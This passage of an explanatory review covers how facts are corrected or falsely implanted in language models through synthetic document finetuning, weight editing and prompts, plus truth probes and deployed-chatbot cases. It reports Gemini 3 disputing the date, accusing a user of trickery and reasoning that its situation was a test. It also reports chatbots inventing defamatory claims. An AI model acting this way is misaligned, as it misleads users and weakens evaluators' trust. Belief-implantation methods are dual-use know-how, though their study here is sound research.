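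| False event from after it | 5 | The Syrian government crushed the uprising of December 2024 |

For prompting, the researchers had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts (the instructions that an operator places before a conversation), each meant to be as convincing as possible, and used the most effective one. For weight editing, they split each description into single-sentence facts and inserted these with AlphaEdit.

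Another language model then judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth. The researchers generally left out ambiguous responses, so the belief rate is

$$B=\frac{n_{\text{false}}}{n_{\text{false}}+n_{\text{true}}}$$

where $n_{\text{false}}$ and $n_{\text{true}}$ are the numbers of responses that fit each version. A model with six responses that fit the false claim, two that fit the truth and twelve ambiguous ones would score 75%, though it clearly used the false claim in less than a third of its responses.

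The first tests measured generality, meaning whether a model applies the claim without being asked about it. One false claim was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked models to write software for a smart oven, draft safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Models with the claim in the prompt and models trained by SDF used it in most of these tasks, though less reliably when a claim contradicted basic knowledge. Edited models mostly failed to use it.

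In another task, the models had to improve a share-trading program. The false claim was that traders are unconsciously drawn to prices at certain ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. The prompted model and the SDF model both built this theory into the program, but the edited model did not. The SDF model had been trained on articles and similar documents, so it was applying the claim to a very different kind of work. Claims taught through SDF only in English also carried over to Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

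Prompting was much less robust than SDF. The researchers told each model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often stopped affirming the claim, while SDF models mostly continued to affirm it, except for some claims that contradicted basic knowledge.

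In August 2022, for example, voters in Kansas rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. The implanted claim was that they had passed it by 52% to 48%. When the models were warned about false finetuning, the prompted model said voters had rejected the amendment, while the SDF model repeated the invented result. The edited model also gave the true result, even though it had been warned to doubt what it had been taught, so the edit had probably never taken effect.

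Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it write up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning before answering. The reasoning made almost no difference to the belief rate, and the model switched between the false claim and the true one partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one response about cakes, it wrote that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F. Across several model families with 1 to 72 billion weights, belief stayed level or rose with size.

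SDF didn't always produce consistent beliefs, though. The model trained on the inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when prompted to criticise a text that stated it.

Belief in the false claim also fell substantially when the researchers showed SDF models what looked like a web search result with a detailed true account. A search result supporting a false claim swayed the original model about as much, so authoritative text in a prompt seems to have this effect on models whether or not they have been trained with SDF. A developer who corrects a model with SDF and gives it web access should therefore still expect the model to repeat the old error when it finds a page containing that error.

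This comparison is a limited guide to correcting a single fact, partly because AlphaEdit links one subject to one object. Here it had to insert a whole story, including awkward clauses such as the margin of the Kansas vote. Adding more rewordings of each fact didn't help. AlphaEdit was designed for facts like (unicorn, number of horns, one), and the tests of single edits to real errors, where ROME did moderately well, are a better guide to correcting those.

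The other is that all 24 implanted claims were meant to be false versions of events or facts. How well SDF worked depended heavily on how plausible the original model found the claim. The researchers measured this by the probability it gave the false answer to multiple-choice questions, which explained nearly 60% of the variance in most of the belief scores. A correction should therefore be easiest where the model already half-knows the truth and hardest against a popular misconception. (For events after the end of the training text, the original model often favoured the false version before any training, so high scores there are weak evidence that SDF implanted anything.)

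### What truth probes can and cannot show

A model might go along with a claim while its internal states still mark the claim as false. To look for this, Slocum and colleagues used truth probes, simple classifiers that try to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal state. If $h$ is the state at the last token of a statement, the probe computes

$$P(\text{true})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

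The list of numbers $w$ and the number $b$ come from training the probe on 200 statements known to be true or false. Each statement put something, such as a company or a plant, into the right or wrong category. The researchers then applied the probe to the true and false answers to questions about the implanted claim. A method passed only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

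Prompting and SDF both passed the probe test for most claims, but not for the most implausible ones. This test calls for caution because the same prompting failed when someone challenged the model. A probe can classify a statement as true even if the model will abandon it two turns later.

In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a single Llama model with 8 billion weights. The test also included 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a new probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. They call this test adversarial because the probe's training set includes implanted facts labelled as true or false, so the probe can learn to detect any trace that implanted falsehoods share.

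It detected most of them and missed only SDF claims about events. It missed every claim about events after the training text ends, and three of the five about earlier events.

A probe may detect an implanted falsehood without detecting that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than web text does, and the probe responded partly to how normal a statement seemed. Implanting true facts as well was a sensible precaution because it kept the probe from relying only on signs of synthetic training, but it may not have removed every difference between documents about true and false claims.

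A probe's failure to detect a falsehood is also inconclusive, because the probe can detect only a single direction that separates true from false, and the model might represent the difference in a more complicated way. Neither test shows that the model uses this direction when it writes an answer.

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a forum post that replicates some earlier SDF results, argues that measurement is the main problem. It describes language models as having a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that are easy to check. The model that used the inverse cube law but also called it false fits this description. A developer correcting what GPT-2 says about unicorns would therefore learn more from a hundred of the model's unicorn stories than from a probe.

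### Documents that mention a claim in order to deny it

It is a bad idea to correct a misconception by training a model on pages that describe it and label it as false.

Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document stating that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice reduced the model's belief only in claims that contradicted basic knowledge. When asked directly, the model could easily tell that such documents were untrustworthy, but training on them still implanted the more plausible claims.

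Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tried much stronger warnings in *Negation Neglect*. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a textbook on the programming language Python. They generated documents that presented each claim as true, then added several sentences before and after the text saying it was fabricated. They finetuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion weights, for each claim and asked each copy 50 questions. The table shows how often the answers treated the claim as true.

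| What the model received | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| The documents with warnings in the prompt, without training | 15.3% |
| Training on documents that also gave the true version, such as the real winner's name | 39.9% |
| Training on documents that denied the claim in the same sentence, as in "did not win" | 0% and 7% |

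The last row covers only two claims. Everything above it is an average over the six.

Repeating the warning immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim barely helped. When the documents instead described a claim as fiction, or as having a 3% chance of being true, a smaller Qwen3.5 model's belief in it still rose from 12% to more than 97%. GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 also showed the effect.

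The model can evidently understand the warnings, since it mostly rejected the claims when it read the same documents in its prompt. The problem arises in training, where learning that Sheeran won makes the story's sentences easier to predict, even when a warning precedes them. But the model could in principle learn to predict the story only after a warning and to deny it everywhere else.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model can fit documents without accepting the claim in them. They trained a model on heavily labelled documents about an invented eruption of Vesuvius in 2015, together with 150 questions whose answers did not accept the claim. The model learned to deny the eruption, and it predicted new documents of the same kind just as well as a model trained in the ordinary way. When the researchers removed the questions and continued training on the documents, the model's belief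 in the eruption quickly rose. They attribute this rise to a bias towards representing claims as true, and leave the origin of the bias open.

The successful wording put the denial inside the claim, so a model that learns to write "Ed Sheeran did not win" also learns the word "not". Even this wording can leave a trace of the false claim, as the 7% result shows. That result came from documents saying that an invented man, Brennan Holloway, was not a dentist. The trained model denied that he was one when asked an open question, but still tended to write "dentist" when filling in a blank. When the researchers stopped training the model to predict words related to dentistry, the rate fell to 1.6%.

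In the unicorn example, the best training sentence is "A unicorn has one horn." If a document has to mention the error, "Unicorns do not have four horns" is much safer than a story about a four-horned herd under the heading "False", but it still links unicorns with the word "four" and doesn't give the right number. Stating the error with a warning next to it is less dangerous in a prompt than in a training document, though the experiments on prompts also suggested leaving the error out.

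### Training a model to accept any fact in its prompt

SDF normally requires new training for each new claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to avoid this by training a model once to treat any facts in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge.

Their main model was Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights. The main training set had about 497,000 synthetic documents covering 1,025 facts. Each document came after a prompt that stated its fact, and the researchers trained the model to predict only the document. They added ordinary questions with either no fact or an irrelevant fact in the prompt, so that the model would behave normally in those cases. They then tested the model on false facts it had not been trained on.

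A response counted as belief only if it acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in the written reasoning. The original model scored 0.09 on simple questions, because when it acted on a fact it usually said where the fact came from. Training on 100 facts raised the score to 0.65, and training on 10,000 raised it to 0.86, so each tenfold increase in the number of facts added about 0.1. The same generator wrote the training and test facts, which probably made the test easier. After training on 4,000 facts, the model scored about 0.6 on 50 false claims from two public datasets.

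The new beliefs were less firm than those from SDF. In one test, a user asked whether the model was sure, then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. With the false fact in its prompt, the original model maintained it through both challenges in 0.6% of conversations, and the trained model did so in 47%. In the researchers' comparison, models that had undergone SDF on a single fact resisted better.

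Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on a fact without mentioning the prompt. This raised the share that survived both challenges to 55%. It also makes the main belief score harder to trust, since the model may only have learned not to mention the prompt.

After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on them about 90% of the time, but it acted on them without citing the prompt no more than 20% of the time. That is a poor result for someone studying belief. It matters less to someone who wants a right answer about unicorns, although a story that mentioned "the provided facts" would read oddly.

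The researchers also used a tool called a Jacobian lens to translate the model's internal state in a middle layer into the words it points towards. They counted how many of the top ten were words such as "false" or "mistaken". The original model averaged 0.534 such words just after a false fact in the prompt and 0.007 after a true one. The trained model averaged 0.013 after a false fact, so it no longer seemed to flag the falsehood. But before reinforcement learning, these counts did not help predict which facts the model would defend (correlation 0.03). Like a truth probe, the lens shows something about how the model represents a fact, but much less about what the model will do when someone objects.

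An operator with such a model could make a correction in one sentence and change it at any time. But the training also makes the model accept falsehoods as readily as true statements. One test used the false claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, and the model calculated the company's age from that date without disputing it. Sutradhar and Roger regard the method as a research tool, not something for deployed models.

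### The costs and side effects of SDF

Generating 40,000 documents for one claim cost Slocum and colleagues about $80 with Claude Haiku 3.5, or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano, excluding the cost of finetuning. This is affordable for one important error, but generating documents for the 10,000 corrections that MEMIT made in a single batch would cost $800,000 at $80 per claim.

One model can be trained on many facts at once. The adversarial probe test put 40 facts into a single model, but the training still used 40,000 documents per fact, or 1.6 million in all.

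The safety organisation Apollo Research describes some practical problems in its notes, *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026). Its researchers used fewer but longer documents, about 9,600 per run, with nearly the same total number of tokens. The documents can be less varied than they look. At one point the name "Sarah Chen" occurred 439,000 times in the collection. After training, gpt-oss-120b ended 2% to 10% of its outputs in gibberish, while Kimi K2.5 almost never did. The gibberish probably occurs because the documents lack the format of a conversation, so the model partly unlearns how to stop.

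Højmark and Scheurer also report that some of their models scored lower on general tests of knowledge and instruction following. Sutradhar and Roger found no clear loss on three such tests, so the damage probably depends on the model and the training settings.

SDF can also make a model bring up the claim where it doesn't belong. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on a false account of how Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, won approval. When a user asked what to consider before choosing a career in healthcare policy, the model mentioned Relyvrio. The standard recipe includes the marker and the web texts to prevent this. They reduced such remarks considerably, though the model still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than before training.

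The Apollo researchers had the opposite problem. Their models could answer direct questions about an implanted fact but often didn't use it in tasks, so the researchers dropped the marker and, in some experiments, the web texts. A developer has to choose between a correction that sometimes fails to come up and one that comes up too often. In the unicorn example, the first would leave the four-horned herd in some stories, and the second might add a remark about horns to a story about horses.

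SDF changes the model's internal states even on text unrelated to the corrected fact. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models' internal states on just the first few tokens of random text before and after finetuning, including SDF on false facts. Adding the difference back into the model made it write text resembling the training documents. An automated investigator given this information was more than 30 times better at identifying specific details of the finetuning than one that could only ask the model questions. Mixing ordinary web text into the training data weakened these traces in Slocum and colleagues' experiments.

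The most worrying side effect is a change in what the model classifies as real. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, and measured the probability of "real" as a share of the combined probability of the two answers. Some of the things were invented and had names that the models had never seen, such as a mineral called orrenite. The SDF figures are averages over 25 models, each trained on documents about one false fact.

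| Model | Real things | Invented things | Famous fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| After SDF on one fact | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.063 |
| Trained to accept facts in its prompt | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.009 |

The gap between real and invented things shrank from 0.938 to 0.620 after SDF. The models became much more likely to accept things that don't exist, after training on a single false fact unrelated to most of those things, but they did not begin to doubt real things. Documents that teach a truth might do less harm here, but none of these measurements used a model trained only on a true correction.

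The original model's score for famous fiction also suggests a limit to Negation Neglect. The model gave places such as Hogwarts almost no chance of being real, although its training text surely included a lot of fiction about them. In ordinary training, many other pages make clear that Hogwarts comes from a book. Finetuning on thousands of documents about one claim doesn't include other pages of this kind.

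This matters for unicorns in particular, because a correction has to teach the model how many horns they have without teaching it that they exist. A note at the top of each document saying that unicorns are fictional may not be enough. It would be safer to mention the legend in the same sentence as the horn, as in "The unicorn of legend has one horn".

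## How corrections are handled in deployed chatbots

Only OpenAI can edit ChatGPT's weights or retrain it, so someone who finds a mistake about themselves has to ask the company to correct it. The best-known request of this kind concerned a simple fact, a date of birth.

### A wrong date of birth

In April 2024 the privacy organisation noyb complained about OpenAI to Austria's data protection authority. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong birth date for a public figure instead of telling users that it didn't know. He asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date, but OpenAI refused, saying that correction wasn't possible. It could block data on certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but only by blocking everything about him. The complaint didn't name him, but noyb's founder,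 Max Schrems, confirmed that he was the complainant (Meyer, *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI’s ‘hallucinations’*, 2024).

Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right to have an organisation correct inaccurate personal data about them. This is easy to apply to a customer database, where a clerk overwrites one entry. A language model has no entry for Schrems's birthday. (The right covers only personal data, so nobody could use it to correct the number of horns on a unicorn.)

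OpenAI's refusal is poor evidence that a correction was impossible in 2024, though it is good evidence of what the company offered then. Two years earlier, researchers had used MEMIT to edit thousands of true answers into GPT-J. GPT-J is much smaller than the models behind ChatGPT, and such edits can damage related facts, so OpenAI may have had good reasons not to try this on ChatGPT. But companies seldom publish the methods they have tried and rejected, so it is hard to tell whether a company is unable to make a correction or has chosen not to.

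It is also unclear whether ChatGPT had a stored date to correct, because noyb reports only that the answers were repeatedly wrong. If ChatGPT gave the same wrong date every time, the weights probably favoured that date, and an edit could have replaced it. If the date kept changing, the model probably had no stored date, and an edit would have had to add one.

The complaint has moved slowly. The Austrian authority attempted a settlement in May 2024 and decided that September that it did not have sole jurisdiction. According to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Irish authority sent the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. At the end of 2025, the log had no later entry and the case was still listed as pending. The Cross-Border Data Forum points out that OpenAI set up an Irish company in February 2024, which made Ireland's authority the lead regulator and may have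 stalled investigations elsewhere. Before Schrems, the Polish security researcher Lukasz Olejnik had complained about OpenAI to Poland's regulator in 2023.

### Removing an answer instead of correcting it

OpenAI has changed its wording since 2024, but it still doesn't promise a correction. That year, it warned in its privacy policy that, given the complexity of its models, it might not be able to correct an error "in every instance" (quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Austria CSO files privacy complaint over ChatGPT misinformation*). In the current version, *Europe privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI says people can request a correction or removal, and that it will consider the request in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models".

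OpenAI's help page *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes the removal process. The person submits links to the chats, proof of identity and reasons why the information is wrong or no longer appropriate. OpenAI then weighs the person's privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. It judges accuracy from the evidence supplied and doesn't investigate disputed facts itself. If it agrees, it prevents the information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses, though the information stays on other websites and in search engines. The page doesn't explain whether OpenAI keeps the information out of responses with a filter, an instruction or further training.

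Removing a wrong birth date would leave ChatGPT with no answer instead of the right one. That is an improvement for the person concerned, but ChatGPT would still fail the most basic test of a correction, which is to give the right date when asked directly.

The simplest way to remove an answer is a filter, a separate program that checks the user's prompt or the model's response and blocks any that match a rule. The filter leaves the weights unchanged and works in every new conversation. A rule that matches a person's name also blocks every true fact about that person and about anyone else with the same name. A narrower rule could block only responses that combine the name with the wrong date, but it might miss an answer that gave the person's age instead.

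### Facts in the system prompt

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude chatbots, which contain several corrections of single facts. The table shows four of them, from the version dated 9 November 2026 in Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026). Haiku 4.5 is a small, fast model whose reliable knowledge ends in January 2025.

| Subject | What the prompt supplies | How the model should use it |
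|---|---|---|
| The 2024 US election | Donald Trump defeated Kamala Harris and took office on 20 January 2025 | Mention it only when relevant |
| Two newer Claude models | Anthropic suspended access on 12 June 2026 because of export controls and restored it on 1 July | Confirm this if asked, and look for newer information |
| An eating disorder helpline | The NEDA helpline has closed for good | Refer people to a different organisation's helpline |
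| The current date | The date and time, which software fills in | Answer as a well-informed person from January 2025 would if talking to someone from that date |

The election result is a surprising inclusion, because the election was before the model's knowledge cutoff. Anthropic gives no reason, but as with Obama and Trump in GPT-2, pages written before the election probably far outnumber the pages that give the result, which span less than three months.

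Only about 50 of the nearly 140 words in the notice about the suspension state what happened. In the rest, Anthropic tells the model that it knows about these events "only from this notice", that it shouldn't deny them, and that things may have changed since. Anthropic could reuse the notice for another model, Claude Opus 5. The programmer Simon Willison quotes it from that model's prompt in a blog post and explains that it keeps the model from giving wrong answers on the subject (Willison, 2026).

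Anthropic seems to have corrected Haiku 4.5 entirely in this way. The October 2025 version of Anthropic's *System prompts* has the same lines about the election and the same model identifier as the November 2026 version. During those 13 months Anthropic kept changing the prompt, and newer models came out, but Haiku 4.5 apparently stayed the same. The prompts apply only to Anthropic's own website and apps, so programmers who build Haiku 4.5 into their own products don't get these corrections unless they add them themselves.

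The published prompts don't come with test results, so they show what Anthropic does but not how well it works. The experiments on prompts suggest it should work well for direct questions, but less reliably when the fact comes up in passing during another task.

For some facts, Anthropic instead instructs the model not to rely on its stored knowledge. When someone asks about a child's medicine, Haiku 4.5 may give a dose only from the product's official label, found by web search or supplied by the user. Without the label, it must not give any number. This one instruction covers thousands of facts, and Anthropic doesn't need to know which of them the model has wrong. However, the instruction also makes the model withhold correct doses when it has no label.

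Anthropic took a similar approach when France called early elections in the summer of 2024. Claude's training text ended in April, so it couldn't give the new dates. The company made the model's knowledge cutoff clearer in the prompt and the user interface.

### Models that dispute the date

Chatbots get the current date wrong unless somebody supplies it, and models have sometimes refused to accept the correction. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3 without internet access in November 2025, the model insisted that it was not yet 2025 and accused him of trickery. It accepted the date once it could search the web, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*.

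A model doesn't always treat the date in its prompt as the current date. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a forum post from the same month, the system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025. Gemini treated this date as the future in its written reasoning and edited a nonfiction newsletter about recent events as if it were fiction.

The problem persisted after the model had access to search. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (jefftk, 2026) describes asking Gemini who led the US Department of War. Gemini correctly answered Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it had dismissed the news reports it found as satire or an alternate reality. In another case, it reasoned that the date in the prompt was further evidence that the whole situation was a test. The final answers were nearly always reasonable, so a tester who looked only at those would have counted the correction as a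 success. The main drawback was the extra text the model wrote before answering.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* traces this "date confusion" mostly to the example responses used in supervised finetuning (SFT), the stage at which a model learns to imitate good answers. The researchers took a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had not been through SFT and finetuned it on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's training data. The confusion appeared when another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had written the responses, but not when the responses came from OLMo's own data.

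Next, the Google DeepMind researchers singled out the small share of prompts that mentioned dates. When they replaced Gemini's responses to these prompts with OLMo's, the confusion went away, even though Gemini had written all the other responses. Deleting these examples instead had almost no effect. Milder signs of the same behaviour elsewhere in the data may have been enough for the model to learn it.

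Date confusion affects many answers, so this case is only a loose guide to correcting one fact. Still, it suggests that a developer who finds the source of an error in the finetuning data should replace it with correct answers instead of just deleting it. Waiting for the next model is also risky. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released after Gemini 3, had the same problem and could pass it on to any model trained on its responses.

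### Errors from search, and errors with no source

Web search lets a chatbot give facts newer than its training text, but only if the model uses it. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, ChatGPT told the magazine *Wired* that the capture had not happened. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?* reports that *Wired* called this expected, given when the models' training data ends. Anthropic tries to prevent such errors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a prompt that tells the model to search without asking permission, especially about deaths, elections and appointments.

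Search can also produce new errors, as in a German case about Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results. In January 2026, overviews stated that two Munich publishers were known for dubious business practices and linked them to companies that ran subscription traps. None of the cited pages made that connection, and the first one listed didn't mention the publishers, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026). The system had apparently confused them with other companies while summarising. If so, the weights contained no false fact about the publishers to edit.

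Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026) orders Google to stop making eight statements about one publisher and seven about the other, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The order applies only to output and doesn't require Google to publish the truth or change its model, so Google could comply by filtering the statements or showing no overview for these searches. The court rejected requests to ban two other claims because the publishers hadn't shown that one, about a debt collection agency, was false, and the other appeared in neither overview, although readers might have inferred it.

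Google argued that the matter was closed because a revision by machine learning had already removed the text. The court disagreed because it could not reliably rule out that the statements would return. It had some reason for caution, since an overview produced eight days after the publishers' first letter was similar in key respects. Other searches during the dispute, however, gave overviews that warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The order is preliminary, and Google planned to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

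An American case has not yet led to any correction. The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over false accusations of sexual assault that he says came from Bard, the predecessor of Gemini. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that a Delaware judge allowed the suit to continue on 24 July 2026. The ruling doesn't order Google to change or withdraw anything.

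A second complaint against OpenAI, which noyb filed in Norway in March 2025, asks for more than the Munich order. ChatGPT had falsely said that a user murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. The complaint asks the regulator to make OpenAI delete this output and finetune the model so that it no longer produces inaccurate results. The Irish authority now leads the case, which was still pending in early 2026.

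It isn't clear what that finetuning should teach. The story was invented, so the model may never have associated the man with murder until it began writing about him. An editor could insert the fact that he has killed nobody, but the model might then invent a fraud or a divorce, and nobody can list every false thing it might write about every private person. Training the model to answer that it has no information about him would cover all such false claims about him and, unlike a correction, wouldn't require anyone to know the truth.
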